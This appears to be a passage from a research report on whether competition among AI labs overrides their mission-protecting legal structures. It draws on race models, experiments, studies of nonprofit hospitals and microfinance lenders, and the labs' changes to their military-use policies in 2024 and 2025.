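| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that teams' knowledge of each other's progress also raises the risk, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a specific reason to cut its precautions.

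The model leaves out a lot. It has one winner, and each team chooses only once, so no team can respond to a rival's choice. It also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, which excludes a lab that wins customers by being careful.

### Where legal form could enter the race

The model doesn't include who owns a team, so a legal form could matter only by changing how much a team wants to win or by limiting the safety levels it can choose. Armstrong and his colleagues give every team the same enmity, so they don't model a race between a mission-driven team and a commercial one, but their rules are enough to work out the outcome of such a race.

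In the earlier example, the two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. If a cap on profits lowers the weaker team's enmity from 1 to 0.5, the stronger team can raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.6, because its rival is less eager to undercut it on safety. If the cap instead lowers the stronger team's enmity, that team still chooses 0.3, because its rival's enmity is still 1. This is a pure case of competitive override, in which a mission-driven leader cuts safety exactly as much as a commercial one would.

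Real profit caps may not lower enmity by much. OpenAI's investors originally agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment, which leaves plenty of reason to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same race model to study a related idea, a promise to share extreme profits.

A minimum safety level works differently. Suppose both teams have an enmity of 1, and one team's board refuses to go below a safety level that everyone knows.

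| Which team has a minimum | What happens | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.3 | 70% |
| The stronger team, at 0.5 | The weaker team wins with a level just under 0.2 | About 80% |
| The stronger team, at 0.9 | The weaker team wins with a level just under 0.6 | About 40% |
| The weaker team, at 0.5 | The stronger team wins with a level just under 0.8 | About 20% |

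So a mild rule at the leading lab can be worse than no rule, and a rule at the second-place lab can do a lot of good by reducing the pressure on the leader. The restrained team doesn't start to act like its rival in any of these cases. If a lab with a protective legal form cuts its precautions, either the form never set a firm minimum or someone weakened it.

### Later models disagree about what danger does

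In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximizing companies that can change speed, pause, or restart at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. A disaster can happen only while the leading company's AI is ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster ends both companies' profits.

The companies race when the danger is low and slow down when it is high so that safety work can keep up. In between, both patterns are stable, so two identical companies might race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other. Companies with no mission can therefore restrain themselves to protect their future profits.

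A formula shows when restraint is worth it for two companies that are level and about to overtake safety. Both do better by slowing down if the hazard of disaster is at least

(1 − *g*) × (α − β).

Here *g* is the pace of safety knowledge as a fraction of the companies' top speed, α measures how much a company's profits grow with its own progress, and β measures how much they shrink with its rival's. If safety knowledge grows at half the companies' top speed and racing would make both companies' profits grow by 4% a month, the threshold is a hazard of 2% a month. Racing can still be stable somewhat above that threshold, even though both companies would prefer to slow down.

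Fudenberg and Koh mention in a footnote that companies that also cared about harm to society would find it easier to sustain restraint. This gives legal form a modest role. It could matter most when the danger is moderate, and matter little when companies would race or slow down anyway.

They also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build up a lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and his colleagues found that knowing more about rivals usually makes things worse. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can frighten a team into cutting its precautions but can't help the teams keep a truce.

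Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic. In this model the first to deploy takes the whole prize, and if one side waits, the other goes ahead. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 20, each side's AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each side 1,000. Going first is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 20 = −30.

Letting the rival go first has an expected value of −0.1 × 1,000 = −100, which is 70 worse than going first. So a lab deploys even though it expects to lose by it. A bigger disaster wouldn't deter the lab, because it would lower both figures equally and leave the gap at 70.

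If the lab thinks its rival's AI has only an 80% chance of being safe, letting the rival win is worth −200, and the advantage of going first rises to 170. A lab has a stronger reason to hurry the more it fears a disaster and the less it trusts its rival to avoid one. Tan calls this the Saviour's Trap.

If that is right, a legal form that protects a lab's safety mission could also protect its reason for racing. Even if the lab's trustees and founders all agreed that it should go faster, it would look as though competition had overridden its legal structure.

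Tan differs from Fudenberg and Koh mainly over what happens when one lab holds back. Tan assumes that the rival deploys. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival can see the pause, fears the same disaster and may stop too. The releases of 2024 and 2025 came one after another, and several labs earned money from them at once. That seems closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setting than to a single winner-takes-all decision, though labs that expect a decisive final step may already be behaving as Tan describes.

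### How much one careful lab achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three identical labs. The race starts when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. At full speed, with half going to that research, the race lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and aren't estimates for real labs.

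A lab accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the total hazard by enough. With *N* labs, the amount needed is

*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π.

- *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which measures impatience.
- κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, 0.075 a month.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, 0.5.

The total reduction needed is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. The 0.75% is three times the discount rate because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its research creates. If the labs followed a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% a month would be enough, because none of them would lose the lead by delaying.

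Some of Gan's calculations suggest how legal forms could affect risk, though Gan doesn't model them. If all three labs counted the whole hazard from their own research, as a public-spirited board might, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. Halving the prize's share of the gains would instead lower the chance to about 49%.

A single careful lab reduces the risk of catastrophe less than a rule that all labs follow. When one lab almost stops its capability research, its rivals cut their own research share only from 50% to 35%, and the modeled chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of what the labs would achieve if they all followed the same rule. With a smaller prize, rivals can even speed up in response to a little restraint.

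These results don't show that competition drives real labs. Gan chose the value of κ that makes racing labs spend half their computing power on research, so the model assumes a strong contest. The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on how dangerous the technology is. Averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes of racing, that share is 65% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, but 44% when it is 25%.

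None of these papers models a lab with a public purpose competing against one that seeks only profit. Economists have modeled such competition between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals.

### What people do when they play at racing

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player moved one step by choosing "safe" or one and a half steps by choosing "unsafe", which also had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a limit of 10%, 60% or 90%.

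The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the limit was higher, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either, but the opponent's last move did. In the fullest versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was less consistent.

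This is some evidence that people react to rivals even when nothing else has changed, which is hard to establish for real labs because of the reflection problem. But the researchers looked for the pattern only after their original hypotheses had failed. Each player's risks also endangered only that player, whereas an AI disaster would harm the other player too. And unlike labs, the players were individuals who played for small payments and didn't answer to a board.

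Intelligence Rising is a more elaborate role-playing game. Two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu. In each turn, every team commits to two policy actions and divides its research effort before learning what the others have done. Teams can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens. Teams that reach the most advanced AI usually have to roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

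*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three of its authors ran between 2020 and 2024. It reports that companies generally raced, and almost always did when all research was public, but it doesn't count how many games turned into races. Governments competed through companies in most games and directly in a large minority of them. Companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Cooperation was rare without pressure from above.

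The games are weak evidence about real companies. The people who ran them had designed them so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI risk or were training to, and may have acted out the race they had read about. The company teams had no trusts or nonprofit parents, so the games can't show whether those would have helped.

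### Amoral drift

A company can abandon its principles even when it isn't in a race. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Hart and Zingales describe "amoral drift", in which a takeover market pushes companies to ignore the harm they do, even when most of their shareholders care about that harm.

Suppose a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of damage to other people. A shareholder who counts each dollar of damage as more than five-sixths of a dollar of profit would vote for the clean option. If most shareholders vote this way, the company stays clean and is worth $100.

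A bidder who cares only about money now offers $120 for the company and promises to buy the shares of anyone who wants to sell. If the bid succeeds, the bidder will force out the remaining shareholders at $110. A small shareholder reasons that their own decision won't determine the outcome. If the bid fails, those who sold at $120 can buy back in at $100. If it succeeds, they get $120 instead of $110. So everyone sells, including people who would have voted against the bid, and the bidder makes $30 by making the company dirty.

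The reverse doesn't happen, because a public-spirited buyer would have to pay $150 for the dirty company, which would be worth only $100 once cleaned up.

The result depends on shareholders' ethics, as ProMarket points out. A shareholder who judges actions by their consequences can sell with a clear conscience, because one sale changes nothing, but one who follows Kant would ask what would happen if everyone sold.

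Hart and Zingales concede that this kind of bid has mostly disappeared in America. Courts have made it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and takeover defenses effectively give shareholders a vote. They think some drift may continue because directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximize the share price.

Founders who want to keep a company clean can hold shares with extra votes, give a foundation a large stake or let like-minded directors choose their successors. Hart and Zingales, like McDonnell and Rozenshtein, doubt that benefit corporations will do much. Hart and Zingales's account of takeovers fits the AI labs poorly, because founders control several of them and OpenAI's nonprofit board had no shareholders who could sell control to a bidder.

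They also question the idea that competition always drives out good behavior. Suppose a factory can make 10 units at a cost of $6 each if it is dirty or $8 if it is clean, and being dirty does $30 of damage. At a price of $10, staying clean costs its owners $20 in profit. If competition pushes the price down to $7, a clean factory would lose money, so the honorable option is to shut down. The owners then give up only the $10 a dirty factory would have made, so they are more likely to choose the honorable option. For AI, this would mean more labs leaving the race, not better behavior by those that stay.

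When there are only two competitors, a company that avoids doing harm may lose the whole market to a rival that does more damage than the company would have done. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is then acceptable for the company to do some harm itself. The argument for doing so is close to the reasoning in Tan's Saviour's Trap.

### Superstakeholders and the firing of Sam Altman

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies protected their boards from shareholders, but they also gave shares or similar claims on profits to their employees and technology suppliers. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as ordinary shareholders do, and they can also cripple the company by leaving.

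Start-ups create superstakeholders because they can't afford to pay for everything in cash. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reportedly took the form of computing credits, and Altman once said that Microsoft could effectively paralyze OpenAI's work by cutting off access to its servers.

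The obvious test case is November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, as it had the right to do. Outside investors began to pull out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing their own stakes at zero. Employees threatened to resign in large numbers, and Microsoft promised all of them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him soon left.

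The episode shows that legal control of a company isn't enough if the people it depends on can leave together. Almost any board would have had this weakness, however public-spirited. An employee who privately agreed with the directors might still have joined the threat to leave, for the same reason that Hart and Zingales' small shareholder sells.

It is much weaker evidence that the desire for profit motivated the employees. Many may have trusted Altman, doubted the board's judgment or worried about their jobs. The chapter describes its account as partly speculative, and it does not identify a safety decision that the board was trying to enforce. A former director said the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission", which could mean many things.

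The chapter suggests paying employees partly in shares that depend on safety results. But such shares typically pay out after three years, while some harms might take decades to appear. Someone would also have to measure safety fairly. Paying in cash would avoid the problem, but a start-up might not have enough.

### Drift without a rival

Superstakeholders can make a lab more commercial even if no rival does anything new. Employees with valuable shares would want those shares to rise even if their lab were the only one in the market. So if OpenAI or Anthropic becomes more commercial, that alone doesn't show competitive override.

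Rivalry still contributes to this kind of drift. OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave because other companies wanted to hire them, and labs have to offer so much equity partly because they bid against each other for engineers and chips. But because this competition is for people and equipment, it could weaken a lab's board even if every rival kept all its safety promises.

Google and Meta have no special legal structure to move away from, and the value of their employees' shares depends on advertising as well as AI. If internal pressure made OpenAI and Anthropic more like ordinary companies, they would come to resemble Google and Meta without copying them. That could explain a gradual convergence, but not why labs would make the same change within a few months of each other.

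## Hospitals and lenders: what larger samples show about ownership and competition

American hospitals are a much better sample than five AI labs for studying whether competition weakens the effect of legal structure on behavior. The country had about 4,500 general hospitals in 2020, according to *When public hospitals go private, low-income patients lose*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. Nonprofits, for-profit companies and governments run them, often in the same city. A nonprofit hospital can earn a surplus but can't pay it out to owners.

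With so many hospitals, researchers can check whether the effect of legal form shrinks where for-profit rivals are common, as competitive override predicts.

### How hospitals responded to a change in payments

In the 1990s California's Disproportionate Share program began paying hospitals extra if they treated many poor patients. This let hospitals earn more from treating patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, Duggan (2000) used the change to compare the three types of hospital owner.

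Government hospitals behaved differently because they have a "soft budget constraint", meaning the government that owns them absorbs much of what they gain or lose. Private nonprofits responded to financial incentives as strongly as for-profits, and Duggan concluded that the people running nonprofits were no more altruistic than those running for-profits. The extra spending didn't improve poor patients' health.

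Taken alone, this average suggests that nonprofit status never did much, with or without competition, but it can hide differences between markets. Duggan (2002), in *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-For-Profit Hospitals*, found that nonprofits in areas with many for-profits responded significantly more than nonprofits elsewhere. Neither tighter finances nor other observable differences between the areas explained the gap. Duggan concluded that nonprofits mimic for-profits when they actively compete with them. In the working paper behind that article, Duggan also reported that nonprofits' governing boards varied between markets in a way consistent with for-profit neighbors making nonprofits more interested in profit. If so, rivals may affect who sits on a nonprofit's board as well as what the board decides.

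The payment reform makes this evidence good because the government, not the hospitals' own conduct, changed the incentive, and local markets with different mixes of owners responded to the same change. Some doubt remains because for-profit companies choose where to operate, and those places may differ in ways nobody recorded. Behaving more like a for-profit also doesn't mean behaving worse here, since the hospitals that sought the money admitted more poor patients, as the program intended.

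### Which services nonprofits offer

A hospital can close an unprofitable department more easily than it can turn away an unprofitable patient. In *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (2007; journal version 2009), Horwitz and Nichols therefore studied 45 medical services at American general hospitals outside rural areas from 1988 to 2005. They sorted the services by profitability and measured the for-profit share of each hospital's local competition, giving more weight to larger or closer hospitals. They counted a share above 15% as high and one below 10% as low.

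The table shows, for four of the services, how much a nonprofit's chance of offering each one differs between the two kinds of market. The differences are adjusted for things like hospital size and the income, age and education of local people.

| Service | Usual profitability | Nonprofit's chance of offering it where the for-profit share is high |
|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery | High | 4.8 percentage points higher |
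| MRI scans | High | 5.8 points higher |
| HIV/AIDS treatment | Low | 5.9 points lower |
| Psychiatric emergency care | Low | 6.0 points lower |

Nonprofits in the high-share markets were less likely to offer every unprofitable service except burn care, where the difference was statistically insignificant.

Home health care makes the pattern more convincing because its profitability changed while the markets stayed much the same. From about 1993 to 1997, when it was profitable, nonprofit hospitals with many for-profit hospitals nearby were more likely than other nonprofits to offer it. Congress then cut what Medicare, the public insurance for older people, paid for it, and the difference disappeared after 1998.

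For-profit hospitals did not differ systematically between the two kinds of market. If the high-share areas simply had more patients who needed heart surgery, for-profit hospitals there should have offered more of it too.

Horwitz and Nichols compare their results with three ideas of what a nonprofit wants:

- If it secretly wants profit, its neighbors' ownership shouldn't change what it offers.
- If it wants the whole community to get care, it should offer more unprofitable services where for-profits neglect them.
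- If it wants to provide as much good care as it can itself, it has to break even, and for-profit neighbors make that harder.

The results fit the third idea best. Suppose a nonprofit hospital earns $10 million a year from heart surgery and spends it on a psychiatric emergency room that loses $10 million. A for-profit hospital opens nearby and takes heart patients who brought in $4 million of those earnings. The nonprofit has to shrink the emergency room or find another profitable service, even though its board's goals haven't changed. An AI lab that pays for safety research out of its sales could be in the same position.

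The study doesn't prove that for-profit neighbors cause the change. When Horwitz and Nichols looked only at changes within each metropolitan area over time, the results mostly pointed the same way, but almost none were statistically significant. For-profit shares had changed too little for this test to reveal much. Horwitz and Nichols also mention that hospitals in one market may become alike through institutional isomorphism, regardless of their individual goals.

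Even if the effect is causal, for-profit competitors seem to move nonprofit hospitals only part of the way toward for-profit behavior. *Rural Hospital Ownership* (Horwitz and Nichols 2011), a companion study, again found that nonprofits with more for-profit competitors leaned toward profitable services. But rural nonprofits were still more likely than for-profits to offer unprofitable services, and they reacted less when a service's profitability changed. *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?* (Horwitz 2005) had already found that each type of urban hospital owner specialized in services according to their profitability, and that different aims explained this better than different access to capital.

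### A theory of nonprofits in competitive markets

Lakdawalla and Philipson (2006), in *The nonprofit sector and industry performance*, argue that economists can treat a nonprofit as a for-profit with lower costs. The steps are clearest in an earlier chapter, Philipson and Lakdawalla (2001), in *Medical Care Output and Productivity in the Nonprofit Sector*. It starts with a donor who controls a hospital and values treating people as well as having money. The hospital then behaves as if each treatment sold for

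price + what one more treatment is worth to the donor.

If the price is $1,000 per patient and the donor would give up $100 to see one more patient treated, the hospital acts like a profit-maximizer that can charge $1,100. It treats more patients than an ordinary company would but responds to changes in price and cost by the same logic.

In a perfectly competitive market with free entry, for-profit hospitals keep opening as long as the price is above their lowest possible average cost, so competition pushes the price down to that level and economic profits disappear. Malani, Philipson and David (2003) point out in *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector* that the limit on profits that formally distinguishes a nonprofit then has no practical effect, because there are no profits to limit.

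The theory's main result is about the industry as a whole. If there were enough public-spirited founders to meet all demand, they would accept prices too low to keep for-profits in the industry. If such founders are scarce, for-profits supply the rest. Suppose a city needs 1,000 hospital beds, of which nonprofits provide 700 and for-profits 300. If a new rule makes the nonprofits give up 100 beds, for-profits add 100, and the city still has 1,000. The rule has changed only who owns the beds, although every nonprofit may still care about patients as much as it did before.

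That resembles the worry that a careful lab's restraint achieves nothing because someone else will build the system anyway. But the result depends on an unlimited supply of equally good for-profit entrants, and very few companies can afford to train a frontier model. When entry is hard, profits can last, so limiting them has an effect. *Nonprofit Production and Competition*, an earlier theoretical paper, argues that the chance of profits raises the cost of choosing nonprofit status. This seems closer to OpenAI's history, in which the nonprofit form became harder to keep as the sums of money grew.

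The theory also fits hospitals poorly. It assumes that donations sustain nonprofits, but Malani and his colleagues note that donations are a tiny part of hospital revenue. They add that the model would make the same predictions about the industry if every owner cared only about profit and some got tax breaks. Horwitz and Nichols say the theory implies that only for-profits should respond to changes in the market. In their data, however, nonprofits' services vary with the local mix of owners, while for-profits' services show no clear pattern.

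### Nonprofits with little competition

In *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, Capps, Carlton and David (2017) examined California hospital data from 2001 to 2011. They found no evidence that nonprofits were more likely than for-profits to respond to greater market power by giving more charity care or offering unprofitable services. If competition keeps nonprofits from pursuing their missions, those with few competitors should do more good.

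Gaynor and Vogt (2003), in *Competition Among Hospitals*, reached a similar conclusion about prices. They simulated a merger of two for-profit hospital chains in California. In San Luis Obispo County, where the merger created a near monopoly, simulated prices rose by up to 58%, and they would have risen almost as much if the chains had been nonprofits. These results are predictions from a model fitted to real hospitals, so they are weaker evidence than an observed price rise.

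These findings count against competitive override and for the view that the legal form was weak to begin with. They don't directly contradict Horwitz and Nichols, who adjusted for market concentration and examined who owned the competing hospitals. The kind of rival may matter more than the number of rivals, because a nonprofit surrounded by other nonprofits may face plenty of competition without any of them taking its profitable patients.

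Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals have also converged in size without much imitation. In 1960 the average nonprofit hospital had more than three times as many beds as the average for-profit, but by 2000 it was only 32% larger. David (2009), in *The Convergence Between For-Profit and Nonprofit Hospitals in the United States*, attributes this partly to population growth, the declining role of government hospitals and more government involvement in health care. In an earlier version of the paper, David found that most of the convergence came from hospitals opening, closing and switching owners, rather than from existing hospitals growing or shrinking. The change in the averages therefore does not by itself show that the two types were copying each other.

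A change of owner can still change a hospital. In *The Impact of Privatization*, Duggan, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied 258 public hospitals that passed to private operators between 2000 and 2018. The number of patients admitted fell by 8.5% and full-time staff by about 8%, according to SIEPR. The new operators could be nonprofit or for-profit, so the study shows what happens when a government gives up control, not when a nonprofit becomes a company.

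### Mission drift among microfinance lenders

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks won't serve. Many started as charities and later looked for commercial funding. This led to fears of "mission drift", a move toward richer customers who are cheaper to serve. Researchers usually measure this drift by average loan size, since poorer people tend to borrow less.

Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, looked for mission drift in eleven years of data on lenders in many countries. Across the industry, the average loan had not grown, and lenders had not shifted toward city customers or from group loans to individual ones. But lenders were still under pressure to make larger loans, which went with higher profit per customer. Larger loans also went with higher costs, so a lender that kept its costs down could become more profitable without leaving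 poor customers behind. All the lenders had paid for or received a professional rating, so they may have been more businesslike than most from the start, and the study would miss any drift that happened before its data began.

*On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (Armendáriz and Szafarz, 2011) questions whether loan size can show that a lender has drifted from its mission, because a lender may make large loans to pay for small ones. Suppose a lender has 100 loans of $200 each. It adds 50 loans of $1,000 and uses the profit to make another 100 loans of $200. The average loan rises from $200 to $360, which looks like drift, although the lender now serves twice as many poor people. Growth in Anthropic's commercial sales is hard to interpret for the same reason, since it could mean that the company has abandoned its purpose or that it is using the revenue to fund that purpose.

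The microfinance evidence is more about commercial funding than for-profit rivals, so it doesn't directly test competitive override. It does show that organizations under commercial pressure don't always drift from their missions, at least on average and by the available measures.

### Why the labs are a different case

Researchers can compare a nonprofit hospital that has many for-profit neighbors with a similar one elsewhere that has few. They can't do the same with AI labs, because all five compete in much the same market against much the same rivals. There is no other market where they could observe how OpenAI behaves without Google and Meta as competitors.

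The size of the hospital effect also may not apply to labs. Horwitz and Nichols counted a for-profit market share above 15% as high, and for-profits handled only about 11% of urban hospital admissions in the years they studied. Nearly all of the labs' competitors are profit-seeking companies, a far higher share than in those hospital markets. Nonprofit hospitals also don't give their doctors equity, whereas employees and suppliers with a financial stake in a lab can push it toward the amoral drift that Hart and Zingales described.

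Public insurers set many of the prices that hospitals receive, so researchers can study price changes that no hospital chose, and hospitals compete largely through the services they offer. Labs set their own prices and can cut them to win customers, so competition may reduce their budgets for unprofitable work faster than it does for hospitals.

Hospital markets are local as well. If one hospital closes its psychiatric emergency room, hospitals three states away lose no patients and have no reason to respond. A new AI model, by contrast, is available to every other lab's customers on the day it comes out.

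Finally, hospital technology changes more slowly than AI. A hospital board deciding whether to keep a burn unit can take a year and look at what happened elsewhere. Open-heart surgery was profitable throughout the 18 years that Horwitz and Nichols studied, while AI labs replace their leading models within months. A lab's board therefore has much less time to decide whether a rival's move requires a response, and its mission might not survive competition at that pace even if it would survive slower competition.

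## The record on military use, 2024 and 2025

At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Meta banned military use of their models, and Google had promised not to build AI for weapons. By July 2025, OpenAI had dropped its ban, Meta had made an exception for American defense users, and Google had withdrawn its promise. The Pentagon had also announced awards to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI on a single day. But the labs' rules still differed, as they had at the start. The timing also suggests that the labs were responding more to their shared customer than to each other.

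### Google's pledge of 2018

Google's promise came out of a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against it in April 2018 and that dozens of workers resigned the next month. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on June 7 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. In the version that Google still had online in 2024, the company promised not to design or deploy four kinds of technology:

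- anything likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks"
- weapons, or anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"
- surveillance tools "violating internationally accepted norms"
- anything whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

In the same announcement, Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to SpaceWar's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). Still, Google, an ordinary listed company, had given up Pentagon work because its engineers objected, with no trust or nonprofit parent to force the decision.

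### How the rules changed

OpenAI was the first to change its policy on military use. Until January 10, 2024, it banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. The new version omitted the words "military and warfare". It told people not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example.

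OpenAI described the change as part of a rewrite to make the page clearer. A spokesperson added that the company wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a statement that Verdict printed, OpenAI said it hadn't been clear whether the old wording, "military," allowed such projects.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the old policy plainly ruled out military work, while the new one emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law. The change loosened the policy, because developing weapons is often lawful. It is less clear how much the old ban had restrained anyone. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and American military personnel already seemed to be using ChatGPT for paperwork.

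Anthropic's change was narrower. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) applied to everyone who used its tools. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), effective June 6, 2024, allowed the company to agree to different terms with "certain governmental customers" if it judged the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. Anthropic said selected agencies could now use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", such as spotting covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. It kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. It also limited the exceptions to models in a lower-risk tier of its safety framework.

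On November 4, 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American government agencies and their contractors for defense and national security. Its Llama 3 license policy had banned uses that included "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) and listed partners including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Another partner, Scale AI, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities. Startup Daily reported that the exception also covered agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

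Meta kept the general ban, though. Its 2025 *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* contains the same words, so military use remained prohibited for anyone Meta hadn't exempted.

Google came last, on February 4, 2025, and deleted all four of its pledges. In the accompanying blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*, two executives promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to check that benefits substantially outweigh risks. They didn't mention that Google had removed the weapons and surveillance pledges. Three senators complained about that omission and asked Google to explain its reasons in a letter published two weeks later by Senator Markey's office (2025).

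| Lab | Rule at the start of 2024 | Rule after the change | Limit on weapons after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ban on "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | Ban on harming people | No developing or using weapons |
| Anthropic | One policy for all users | Separate terms for selected government agencies | No designing or using weapons |
| Meta | Ban on military use | Same ban, with exceptions for the US and some allies | Ban still covers users without an exception |
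| Google | No AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Respect for international law and human rights; benefits must outweigh risks | None by name in its principles |

Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026) says all four companies opposed military use at the start of 2024 and reversed their positions within a year. That is roughly right for OpenAI but fits Google poorly, since Google had never ruled out military work and took thirteen months to change its principles. There is also little evidence that Anthropic had opposed military use. Hays (2024), in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*, contrasts Meta's and OpenAI's explicit bans with Anthropic's aim of making Claude "harmless", a much vaguer commitment.

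### From permission to contracts

Most of OpenAI's efforts to sell to the military came after it changed its policy. Microsoft put GPT-4 on a top-secret government cloud in May 2024. In August, according to Fortune (2024), Microsoft and the data company Palantir agreed to offer military and intelligence agencies OpenAI's models together with Palantir's targeting and analysis tools. OpenAI also sought defense business directly. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes its partnership with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy from private companies with little paperwork.

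On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that they and Amazon's cloud business would give American intelligence and defense agencies access to Claude on a system cleared for classified work. They said the agencies could use Claude to sort large amounts of data, spot trends, review documents and help officials make decisions quickly.

OpenAI moved closer to combat on December 4. *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (Anduril and OpenAI, 2024) describes a plan to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's defense systems to "detect, assess and respond to" drone attacks, and to train the models on Anduril's records of drone threats. Shooting down drones is defensive, but it usually requires a weapon. In January, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, had told The Intercept that replacing "military and warfare" with "weapons" could leave room for this sort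 of work, since OpenAI could support military operations as long as it wasn't developing weapons in a narrow sense.

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build agents for military and office work. Meta wasn't on the list. By that September, Meta was working with Anduril to develop wearable devices for soldiers, according to its *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025).

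The remaining limits had some effect. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's surveillance policy, and the Trump administration was annoyed about it. Anthropic later said that its Pentagon contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance, and its limit on such surveillance became one of the issues in the 2026 dispute over "any lawful use". But outsiders can't easily check whether customers follow such limits. When a customer runs a model on a classified network, even most of the lab's staff may not know how the customer uses it.

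After February 2025, the labs with a nonprofit parent or a trust still banned weapons by name for all their customers, while Google's principles no longer did. This difference is consistent with a modest effect of legal form. But Google had kept its own weapons pledge for more than six years without any such structure, and OpenAI's ban didn't prevent the Anduril deal.

### Srnicek's explanation

In *Silicon Empires* (2026), the political economist Nick Srnicek argues that the shift happened partly because frontier models cost so much to build and run that companies found defense budgets hard to ignore. Hays found the same pressure in 2024, when the industry's costs had already reached hundreds of billions of dollars and companies needed to show some return.

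Srnicek uses geopolitics to explain why several companies moved into military work at about the same time, which cost alone doesn't account for. In Public Seminar's summary of his argument, American technology companies used to prosper under a consensus that favored free trade and free-flowing data. Washington has since moved toward a nationalism that treats China as the opponent and accepts heavy state intervention. AI companies also need the government's help to get land, energy, water and minerals for their data centers. On this view, military work is part of a wider alliance between the companies and the government, and the labs moved together because of a common cause.

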